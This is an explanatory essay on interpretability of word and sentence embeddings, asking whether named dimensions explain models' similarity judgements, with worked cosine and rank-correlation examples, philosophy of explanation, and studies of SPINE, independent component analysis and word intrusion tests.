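# Do the dimensions of word and sentence embeddings explain a model's semantic judgements?

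## Embeddings, similarity scores and semantic judgements

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, sentence or document in a language model. The numbers act as coordinates, placing the text at a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Words with related meanings tend to lie close together, so a program can compare meanings by comparing numbers. Semantic search, document clustering and the systems that fetch passages for chatbots all depend on this.

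A typical word embedding from the 2010s has 300 numbers. Meta's Llama 3 model uses 4,096 per word and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see why a model treats "dog" as closer to "cat" than to "chair". Researchers therefore often reduce the list to a few dimensions, name each one, for example "size" or "danger", and use the named dimensions to explain the model's semantic judgements. A semantic judgement here means any output about how meanings relate: a similarity score, a ranking of a word's nearest neighbours, or a statement such as "winter is more cruel than kind". Whether these dimensions do explain the judgements depends a good deal on where the numbers come from.

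### How a word gets its vector

In the 1950s linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. This is the distributional hypothesis, and every method below relies on it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because words like "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

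The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count a word's neighbours in a large body of text, such as the four words on either side of each occurrence. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" appears twice. Near "digital", "pie" appears 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. A word's vector is its row of counts, so each coordinate has an obvious label, the neighbouring word it counts. The drawback is that the vector needs an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and most entries are zero.

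In 2013 a team at Google found an efficient way to produce short word vectors with few zeros. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now known as word2vec, and *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, the training technique most people now associate with it. The program starts by giving every word a random vector, then goes through the text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it shifts the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" so that their dot product (the result of multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products) goes up. It also draws a few words at random, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and shifts their vectors so that their dot products with "apricot" go down. After enough text, the dot product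 of two vectors predicts whether the two words are likely to occur together. The researchers use this prediction task only to obtain the vectors.

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), from Stanford, reaches a similar result from co-occurrence counts. It starts from the observation that ratios of co-occurrence are more informative than raw frequencies. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it was 0.96. GloVe therefore fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of how often the words occur together.

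Both methods produce static embeddings, meaning one fixed vector per word. "Bank" gets the same 300 numbers whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Later models such as BERT, and the large language models behind today's chatbots, compute contextual embeddings, in which the vector for "bank" depends on the words around it. These models also process text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for each word, so to identify a word's embedding, one has to specify both the sentence and the layer.

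To represent a whole sentence, models usually combine the last-layer vectors of all its tokens into one vector of fixed size, often by averaging (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*). Embedding models sold for search work on whole sentences, but people also use them on single words, which can go wrong. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) gave seven such models bare words and then the same words with a short prefix such as "meaning:". For one model, voyage-3, the prefix changed the words' vectors so much that their similarities went from having no relation to human judgement to matching it fairly well.

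### Cosine similarity, worked by hand

The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. Scale each vector to length one, multiply matching coordinates, and add up the products:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths matters because common words have larger counts, and so longer vectors, and would otherwise look similar to everything.

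Suppose a model had only three coordinates, which someone had labelled "alive", "found in homes" and "soft", and that it represented cat as (2, 2, 1), dog as (6, 3, 2) and sofa as (−1, 2, 2). These numbers are invented to give the vectors whole-number lengths of 3, 7 and 3. The "alive" coordinate contributes 2 × 6 / (3 × 7), or 0.571, to the cosine similarity between cat and dog. The contributions of the other coordinates, and those for other pairs of words, are calculated the same way.

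| Pair | alive | found in homes | soft | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.952 |
| cat, sofa | −0.222 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.444 |

This is about as good as an explanation of a similarity score can get. Cat and dog score high mainly because both are alive. Cat and sofa have some similarity because both are soft and found indoors, but their score is lower because sofas are inanimate. The contributions add up exactly to the score.

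Word counts can be read the same way. Using only the columns "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information". Nearly all of it comes from "data" and "computer", in a ratio of about 55 to 45.

The cosine of two real 300-number embeddings is also a sum, of 300 products that anyone can print out, but the coordinates have no labels. Jurafsky and Martin say they "don't have a clear interpretation", and the training methods make it fairly clear why. Word2vec and GloVe adjust the vectors only to get the dot products right. Neither objective rewards any single coordinate for meaning something by itself, and rotating all the axes together would leave every score unchanged. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, compared hand-made features to a game of 20 Questions,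 with questions such as whether something is an animal or is furry. She called the features that a network learns "a grab bag of stuff".

### The score, the stated answer and the human judgement

So far, "the model's judgement" has meant the cosine between two embeddings. But one can also ask a language model whether a cat is more like a rat or a meow and get a written answer, and people make such judgements too. These three kinds of judgement are easy to confuse, especially since papers on the subject tend to call all of them "similarity".

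In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) compared both embedding similarities and models' stated judgements with human judgements. They used 2,539 word triplets, for each of which at least 17 people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They recorded which word had the higher cosine similarity to the third inside the model and, for models trained to follow instructions, which word the model named when asked. They then calculated the share of triplets on which each choice matched the human majority. Guessing would score about 0.50, and a typical individual scored 0.82.

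| Model | Choice by cosine | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The cosine figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best. Still, in the smallest models, similarities between vectors match human judgements almost as well as people's judgements match each other, while the models' typed answers are no better than chance. Even a good explanation of the vectors in Llama-3.2-1B would be a poor guide to the model's answers.

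The gap closes at around 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but I don't think the table shows that the problem has gone away. Two methods that each match the majority 82% of the time could still disagree with each other on up to 36% of the triplets.

Matching totals also don't show that people and models make the same choices. When asked to pair "cat" with "rat" or "meow", most people chose "meow", but the vectors of every model without instruction training matched it with "rat". Linhardt and colleagues suspect that people often pair words by association, while the vectors reflect the type of thing each word names, but they base this on only a handful of examples.

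Larger models can show a related gap. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave three models pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as a muddy river bank and a bank that takes deposits. The two vectors for "bank" moved apart in the middle layers and partly came back together in the late layers, where the models' next-word predictions for the two sentences differed most. When the researchers replaced the late-layer vector in one sentence with the vector from the other, the predictions followed the replacement. The late-layer vectors therefore still carried the distinction and influenced the predictions, but cosine similarity understated it. This is relevant to typed answers too, since a model produces them through next-word predictions. Scott and colleagues also cite a 2024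 study by Capone and others, in which models' stated similarity ratings tracked human ratings moderately well but correlated only weakly with the similarities of the models' own embeddings.

How closely a model's semantic judgements match its internal vectors also depends on the task. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) reports more than 17.5 million trials with eight models. Similarities calculated from forced choices, where the model picks from a given set of words, matched the models' internal vectors substantially better than those from free association, where it responds with any word it associates with the prompt.

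### Human ratings and rank correlation

The human judgements in these comparisons usually come from a published set of ratings. One of the most widely used is SimLex-999, which has 999 pairs of words. To build it, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) recruited 500 native English speakers online to rate pairs on a slider from 0 to 6. About 50 people rated each pair. The researchers then dropped 99 raters whose answers were out of line with the rest or who failed check questions, and averaged the remaining ratings.

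The instructions needed care because people may call two things "similar" when they are only related, as coffee and cups are. An older set, WordSim-353, left this distinction unclear, and its raters gave coffee and cup 6.8 out of 10, more than they gave car and train. Hill and colleagues told their raters that cup and mug are synonyms, that alligator and crocodile are nearly so, and that car and tyre are merely related and should score low. A model can therefore do well on one set and badly on the other with the same vectors. Other researchers avoid scales and show people three items at a time. In the THINGS collection, which *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses to test language models, people choose the odd one out.

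A slider rating and a cosine are in different units, so researchers compare only the order. They rank the pairs by human rating, rank them again by the model's score, and compute Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). With n pairs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. Here are five real SimLex-999 pairs, with ratings on the published scale of 0 to 10, next to invented cosines.

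| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Cosine (invented) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanish, disappear | 9.8 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| belief, impression | 5.95 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| muscle, bone | 3.65 | 3 | 0.62 | 2 | 1 |
| modest, flexible | 0.98 | 4 | 0.15 | 5 | 1 |
| hole, agreement | 0.3 | 5 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because the formula uses only ranks, ρ would still be 0.8 if the cosines were all compressed to between 0.90 and 0.95 in the same order.

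The models that Hill and colleagues tested in 2014 scored between 0.098 and 0.414 on SimLex-999. The best result in Ranjan's tests was 0.692, from a Cohere embedding model with a prefix in front of each word. This doesn't show that the model outperforms human raters, who agreed with one another at 0.67, because the human figure compares one person with another, while the model is compared with the average of many people, which is a steadier target. On WordSim-353, comparing people with the average instead of with one another raised the human figure from 0.611 to 0.756.

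The same measure can be applied to a model's stated answers. On another set of words, *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation with human ratings of 0.736 for the ratings GPT-4o-mini gave when asked, 0.643 for GloVe's vectors and 0.437 for OpenAI's Ada embeddings. GloVe, a ten-year-old static embedding, scored well above the much newer Ada, which is a reason not to read too much into any single benchmark.

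Even a perfect ρ would not show why the model orders the pairs as it does. Two texts can get a high cosine because they share a meaning, a topic or just some words, and Opitz and colleagues point out that the score does not distinguish these cases. They add that outputs in sensitive fields may have to be justified, perhaps even in a legal setting. In the toy cat and dog example, three labelled products were enough to explain the score, but a real model has 300 or 4,000 products with no labels. If researchers replace those numbers with a few named dimensions, does that explain the model's judgement?

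## What a set of dimensions must do to explain a judgement

The case for treating named dimensions as explanations comes down to a short argument:

1. The named dimensions describe the embedding.
2. The model computes its judgement from the embedding.
3. So the names explain the judgement.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a model represents animals with three numbers. A researcher sorts a few hundred animals by one of these numbers, finds mice at one end and elephants at the other, and names it "size". The other two numbers have no names. Wolf is (2, 2, 1), dog is (2, 1, 2) and deer is (2, −1, −2), so all three vectors have length 3. The model rates wolf as far more similar to dog than to deer, and someone asks why.

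| Pair | size | unnamed A | unnamed B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf, dog | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 |
| wolf, deer | 4/9 | −2/9 | −2/9 | 0 |

Size contributes as much to the score for wolf and deer as to the score for wolf and dog, so the difference between the scores comes entirely from the two unnamed numbers. "Wolves and dogs are about the same size" therefore doesn't explain why dog scores higher, even though the statement is true, the model encodes size, and size supplies exactly half of the score for wolf and dog.

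The argument fails because a description of the embedding covers how the whole vocabulary is spread out, while a judgement compares two or three particular words. The dishes on a menu may differ mainly in price, but price doesn't explain why someone ordered the soup over a salad that costs the same. Whether a dimension helps also depends on which judgement needs explaining. Size partly explains why wolf and dog get such a high similarity score, but it doesn't explain why wolf is judged closer to dog than to deer.

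### Six conditions

For the names to explain a judgement, the dimensions have to meet six conditions.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Readable | People who see which words score high and low on an axis agree on what it means. |
| Non-arbitrary | No equally good set of axes would tell a different story about the same judgement. |
| Sufficient in coverage | The axes that researchers keep carry what the judgements turn on, for new words and texts too. |
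| About the right target | The dimensions explain this model's judgement, and not a person's or another model's. |
| Causally relevant | Changing a vector along the axis changes the judgement as the name predicts. |
| Usable | A reader who knows the dimensions can predict judgements they haven't seen. |

In the wolf example, size is readable but fails on coverage. Other sets of dimensions could fail differently. A researcher might choose the axes that best match how people rate animals, and so learn more about people than about the model. Or the researcher might find forty axes that are all relevant and correctly named, but too many for any reader to weigh against one another.

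Making dimensions readable also involves interpretation. Offert (2017), in *“I know it when I see it”. Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that any picture of a high-dimensional space in two or three dimensions is already an interpretation, because someone has to decide how to flatten the space. Applying human concepts to the result adds a second layer of interpretation. Offert's example is an image classifier that Yahoo built to detect pornography. When the researcher Gabriel Goh generated the images that the classifier scored as least pornographic, they showed hills and streams, probably because the training data used such scenes as negative examples. Few people would have guessed this from the name "pornographic", so a good name for one end of an axis is not enough to identify what lies at the other end.

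### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than no explanation.

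An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A set of dimensions could likewise be usable, in the sense of helping people predict judgements, without being causally relevant.

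Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation. They also warn against checking explanations against the correct answers, since an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. This weakens the case for dimensions supported mainly by their match with human similarity ratings. Such a match is evidence about which judgements the model should make, but the model may reach them in another way or make different ones.

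Erasure is a better test. Removing the features that an explanation ranks highest should change the output (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should preserve it (sufficiency). Size fails both tests as an explanation of why the model ranks dog above deer in similarity to wolf. Without size, the cosine is 0.8 for wolf and dog and −0.8 for wolf and deer, so the ranking survives. With size alone, all three words become identical and the ranking disappears.

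In forward simulation, another test that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and try to predict the output. This is close to the usable condition. Someone who knew only the animals' sizes would predict a tie.

The non-arbitrary condition also has a counterpart in their paper. Many researchers assume that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. Since rotation doesn't affect cosines, a method that names the dimensions differently after a rotation would be unfaithful by this standard. Jacovi and Goldberg think such all-or-nothing standards are unproductive. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be an input where the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and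 task, or for a given region of inputs. The six conditions also make more sense as matters of degree.

### What would have happened otherwise

The causal condition comes from James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation in the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation on this account has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". If a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant, the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either.

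Size plays the same role in the model's preference for dog. Woodward (2000) defines an intervention as an outside change to one variable such that any change in a second variable is due entirely to the change in the first. A researcher can easily do this with a vector by overwriting one number and leaving the rest alone.

| Wolf's vector | Cosine with dog | Cosine with deer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2, 2, 1) | 8/9 | 0 |
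| Size reversed (−2, 2, 1) | 0 | −8/9 |
| Unnamed numbers reversed (2, −2, −1) | 0 | 8/9 |

Reversing size lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves dog ahead. Reversing the unnamed numbers puts deer ahead.

On this account, a formula can explain something without being a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a formula in which a plant's height equals a constant times its water, plus another constant times its fertiliser, plus unknown influences. If the formula correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with more water, it explains something about the height. A similarity score written as a sum of contributions from a few named dimensions, plus a remainder, has much the same form. Such a formula may also hold only within limits, just as Hooke's law gives the force of a spring only until someone stretches it too far. A set of dimensions that works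 for animals may fail for furniture or legal contracts, and anyone who offers it as an explanation should be able to say roughly where it stops working.

It is easy to show that an axis causally affects cosine similarity, because the score is calculated from all the coordinates and changing nearly any of them changes it. The test is therefore whether the score changes in the way the axis's name predicts. If an axis means size, moving "wolf" towards the large end should bring it closer to "elephant" and take it further from "mouse", but it shouldn't bring it closer to every farm animal. When a model answers in words, an axis may not affect the answer at all. A probe, a simple model trained to read a property out of an embedding, may find a direction for size even if the language model doesn't use that direction when it answers.

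The interventionist account has a weakness that matters for named dimensions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that high-level variables can meet Woodward's condition just as well as detailed physical ones, but that early versions of the theory give no reason to think they explain better. Critics argue further that the most detailed account will always explain best, because it answers the most what-if questions. By that standard, a printout of all 300 products in a cosine is a better explanation than any list of five named dimensions, because it shows completely how the score depends on the two vectors, even though almost nobody would learn anything from it.

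The condition that an explanation be usable is meant to rule out the printout. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on explaining software that detects fake reviews, warns against explanations that are true to the model but that no one can use, and against friendly stories only loosely tied to what the model did.

### When a simplified account still explains

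An explanation that replaces 300 numbers with five named dimensions will inevitably be wrong in some cases. Some critics think such errors invalidate any simplified explanation of a complex model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls their argument the rationalization objection. Critics usually direct it at LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input. The formula works quite differently from the model and sometimes gives different answers, so the critics conclude that it is only a rationalisation.

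Fleisher accepts both facts and rejects the conclusion, because it would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between molecules. At low pressure these interactions hardly affect the result, and leaving them out shows students which factors matter. Some idealisations are more drastic. Biologists use models with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but setting them aside makes it easier to see how sharing benefits bats in the long run.

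Someone who keeps five axes and drops 295 can use the same defence. If the dropped axes make little difference to the judgements in question, the five-axis account can explain them even though it is false in detail.

Fleisher concedes, though, that simplified models of AI systems need the same kind of support as scientific models, including accuracy and predictive power. Physicists, for example, know roughly when the gas law fails. Fleisher admits that many simplified models of AI systems may not have this support yet. For instance, LIME and a rival method called SHAP can pick different features as the most important for the same decision.

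*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) is more demanding. Sullivan borrows an account of idealisation from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. A Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution broke this rule. To save computation, the institute treated nitrogen from roads as if it travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

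Sullivan suggests possible tests of the rule. One checks whether the simplified model gives the same output as the original for every input. Passing it wouldn't be enough, since the simplified model can reach the same outputs in a different way. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the original only about 85% of the time. Another test removes the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation and checks that the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that does this, though the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe are close to it. This test is simple to run on embeddings, by setting the unnamed axes to zero and recomputing the similarities, and the size explanation has already failed it.

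Sullivan also distinguishes how an explanation simplifies a model from how the model simplifies the world. An axis named "danger" might closely match real attack statistics but explain little about why the model puts "shark" near "wolf", and so fail the right-target condition.

A more modest claim is also possible. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes explanatory understanding, which is knowing why something happens, from objectual understanding, which is knowing a subject and grasping how its parts connect, even if the connections are only statistical. It argues that post-hoc explanations can provide some objectual understanding of a model but not explanatory understanding. That seems about right for the size axis. Knowing that the axis runs from mice to elephants tells us something about how the model arranges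 animals, but not why it ranks dog above deer.

### Dimensions and word pairs

One can break up a similarity score by the words in the two texts as well as by dimensions. Suppose a model with two coordinates, "drink" and "quality", compares "good coffee" with "bad coffee". In both texts, "coffee" supplies 3 units of drink and 1 of quality, while "good" supplies 2 of quality and "bad" supplies −2. Multiplying each word's share in one text by each word's share in the other gives this table, again with invented numbers and with a plain dot product instead of the cosine.

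| Word pair | drink | quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, coffee | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| good, coffee | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| coffee, bad | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| good, bad | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 9 | −3 | 6 |

The bottom row explains the score by dimension. The texts are both about a drink, but they differ on its quality. The right-hand column explains the score by word pair. The shared word "coffee" raises it, and "good" against "bad" lowers it. The row and the column each add up to 6. In symbols, if uᵢₖ is the part of coordinate k that comes from word i in the first text, and vⱼₖ is the same for word j in the second, then the pair of words i and j contributes Σₖ uᵢₖvⱼₖ, and dimension k contributes (Σᵢ uᵢₖ)(Σⱼ vⱼₖ).

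In a real model, u and v are hard to find because each word affects the embedding through many layers of non-linear calculation. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, use a method called integrated Jacobians. They start from a reference text made of filler tokens and move towards the real text in small steps. At each step they measure how strongly each coordinate of the embedding responds to each part of the input, then average the results. With enough steps, the contributions of all the word pairs add up to the score. In one example with a score of 0.82, the method matched "coffee" with "coffee" and "not … good" with "bad".

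The exact version requires changes to the model, including shifting all its embeddings so that the blank text's embedding is zero. For the best adjusted model, these changes lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.876 to 0.859. Opitz and colleagues describe a later, approximate version that works on unmodified models. Möller and colleagues also traced most scores to vectors in the middle of the model, where each token's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so the term "word pair" is a slight simplification.

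The other main method, BiLRP, comes from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). It passes the score backwards through the model to the inputs, dividing it at each layer among pairs of units according to how much they contributed. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, tested it on a model they had trained to count matching nouns in two sentences, so they knew which word pairs ought to matter. The cosine similarity between BiLRP's contributions and the expected ones was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a direct comparison of the token vectors. This test is stronger than asking people whether the explanation looks right, although it assumes that the model had learned to count nouns.

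Attributing a score to word pairs doesn't automatically give a short explanation either. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. To get it below 5 points, they needed at least 78% of the pairs. Images have even more pairs, so *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) groups pixels into patches and leaves out contributions near zero to make BiLRP's results easier to read.

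Word pairs show which parts of the texts raised or lowered the score, which is useful to someone checking why a search engine returned a document. They don't show what the parts have in common. Möller and colleagues say that their method can identify the relevant pairs "but not why" they are relevant. Named dimensions are supposed to show why, for example that "good" and "bad" lower the score because they differ in quality. This only works if "quality" is the right name for the dimension.

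## Whether people can name what an axis stands for

To name an axis, a researcher sorts the vocabulary along it and looks for what the words at one end have in common. If these are "wilderness", "ski", "camping" and "mountain", a name is easy to find. But people can find a theme in almost any list, and someone who looks at "robes", "tito", "aviation" and "backward" for long enough may find a name for those too. An axis is readable only if people who haven't heard the researcher's name for it find the same theme in the words.

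### The word intrusion test

The standard measure is the word intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and others devised in 2009 for topic models (programs that sort documents by theme). The tester takes the four highest-scoring words on an axis, adds an "intruder" that scores low on it, shuffles the five and asks people which one doesn't belong. With "senator" as an invented intruder, the two lists above become:

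- camping, wilderness, senator, mountain, ski
- robes, tito, senator, aviation, backward

Almost anyone will pick "senator" from the first list. With the second, people will mostly have to guess, and guesses will be right 20% of the time.

Both sets of words come from *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017). The first is from an axis the researchers made from GloVe vectors, and the second is from an ordinary GloVe axis. In their tests, the intruder had to rank in the bottom half of the axis being tested and the top 10% of another, presumably so that it wouldn't stand out just for being obscure.

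### Sparse, non-negative vectors

SPINE is one of several methods that make word vectors sparse (mostly zeros) and non-negative. The idea draws on studies in which people list the properties of things, usually naming a few that are present and ignoring those that are absent. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell produced such vectors directly from co-occurrence counts, using a form of matrix factorisation in which a word's features can add up but never cancel out.

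SPINE starts with trained GloVe or word2vec vectors. A small neural network converts each word's 300 numbers into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, then uses them to approximate the original 300. It is an early network similar to the sparse autoencoders that researchers now apply to large language models. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any axis whose average value across the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. It also pushes each value z towards 0 or 1 by adding a penalty of z(1 − z), which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5.

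Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 axes of each kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

| Axes | Intruder found, starting from GloVe | Intruder found, starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 23% | 26% |
| Sparse overcomplete vectors | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

With 300 questions, guessing would usually score between about 15% and 25%, so these results don't show that GloVe's own axes are readable at all. The sparse overcomplete vectors in the middle row had looked better in their original test. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) reports that average agreement between judges rose from 57% for ordinary vectors to 71% for the sparse ones.

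*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compared SPINE, on French words, with a method that builds 4,708 axes from communities in a network of words. On a sample of 200 axes, people found intruders about equally often for both methods.

SPINE makes the axes easier to read by replacing the original vectors with new ones, which may not give the same similarity scores. In the original tests, the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. But those tests used a vocabulary of about 15,000 words. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) retrained SPINE on nearly 288,000 words. Its average correlation over 13 sets of ratings was 0.207, compared with 0.552 for the GloVe vectors it came from. Because the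 two differ so much, naming the retrained SPINE's axes would do little to explain GloVe's judgements.

Subramanian and colleagues mention an extreme case in which every word gets its own axis. People could then name what every axis stands for, but the cosine similarity between any two different words would be zero.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis, or ICA, avoids much of this problem because it only rescales and rotates the existing space. Its original purpose was to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking at once in a recording. Applied to embeddings, it has three steps:

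1. Centre the vectors, so that the average on each axis is zero.
2. Whiten them, so that all axes have equal variance and are uncorrelated.
3. Rotate the axes to the position where the values on each one look as little as possible like a bell curve.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) writes the independent components as S = XAR, where X holds the centred embeddings, A whitens them and R rotates them.

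The third step works because the values of a mixture tend to form a shape closer to a bell curve than the values of its parts do. A single die lands on each number equally often, but two dice total seven far more often than two or twelve. The directions whose values look least like a bell curve are therefore the most likely to be unmixed.

Suppose "lion" has the values (3, 0) on two axes for animals and music, and "violin" has (0, 3). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives roughly (2.1, −2.1) and (2.1, 2.1), so each word now has a nonzero value on both. The squares of the values add up to 18 either way, so variance can't be used to tell the two sets of axes apart. The fourth powers add up to 162 before the turn and 81 after it. Kurtosis, a common measure of departure from a bell curve, depends on fourth powers, so it can be used to pick out the unmixed axes.

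In real embeddings, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that "ferrari" has large values on two axes, one whose top words concern cars and one whose top words concern Italy. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) multiplied each word's value on a "sound" component by its value on an "animals" component. The words with the highest products included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

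Musil and Mareček also ran the intruder test on 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings. They tested both ends of every axis, which made 1,024 questions for each set of axes. Three human annotators and two language models served as judges.

| Axes | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec's own | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Principal components | not tested | 27% | not tested |
| Independent components | 42% | 46% | 51% |

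The 42% score is not comparable with SPINE's 75%, because SPINE's score comes from majority votes and from only one end of each axis. Independent components are usually readable at one end only. On a typical component, most words have values near zero, while a small group has values far from zero on one side. Which side depends on chance. About 70% of the components had this one-sided shape, and the rest seemed to be mostly noise.

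Musil and Mareček therefore put the highest possible score at about 50%. This leaves out lucky guesses at the unreadable ends, which would raise it to 60%. The actual scores can be corrected for guessing too. If people always find the intruder when an end is readable and guess otherwise, the score will be r + 0.2(1 − r), where r is the share of readable ends. A score of 42% then means that about 27% of the ends are readable. If no component has two readable ends, 54% of the components have one, which narrowly supports Musil and Mareček's conclusion that most components are interpretable.

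Because the components are one-sided, a name describes only their high values. A high value on the "animals" component suggests an animal, but a low value doesn't suggest the opposite of an animal. Scales built from pairs of opposite words, by contrast, are designed to have a meaning at both ends.

On word2vec's own axes, all three annotators agreed on the intruder in 9% of the questions and on the same wrong word in 12%. Three people guessing independently would agree on a wrong word only about 3% of the time, so people see themes that have nothing to do with the axis. For independent components, all three agreed on the intruder in 19% of the questions and on a wrong word in 8%.

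Language models are imperfect judges of whether people can name an axis. GPT-3.5 favoured words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, moved the intruder each time and required at least three correct answers. This procedure makes the models' scores hard to compare with people's. GPT-4 may also recognise rare names and technical terms that the annotators didn't know, and an axis that only GPT-4 can interpret doesn't help the people the explanation is meant for.

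### Scoring axes without judges

The SPINE tests alone took 5,400 human answers, so several researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. One of these, the distance ratio, divides the average distance between the intruder and an axis's top words by the average distance among those top words, then averages the result over all axes. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another. Yamagiwa and colleagues got 1.57 for independent components, 1.26 for varimax (an older rotation method), 1.13 for principal components and 1.04 for whitening with no further rotation.

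This ranking agrees with the limited human results, but the distances come from the embedding being tested. If a model places some words close together for a reason no person would recognise, the ratio will be high even though people cannot interpret the axis.

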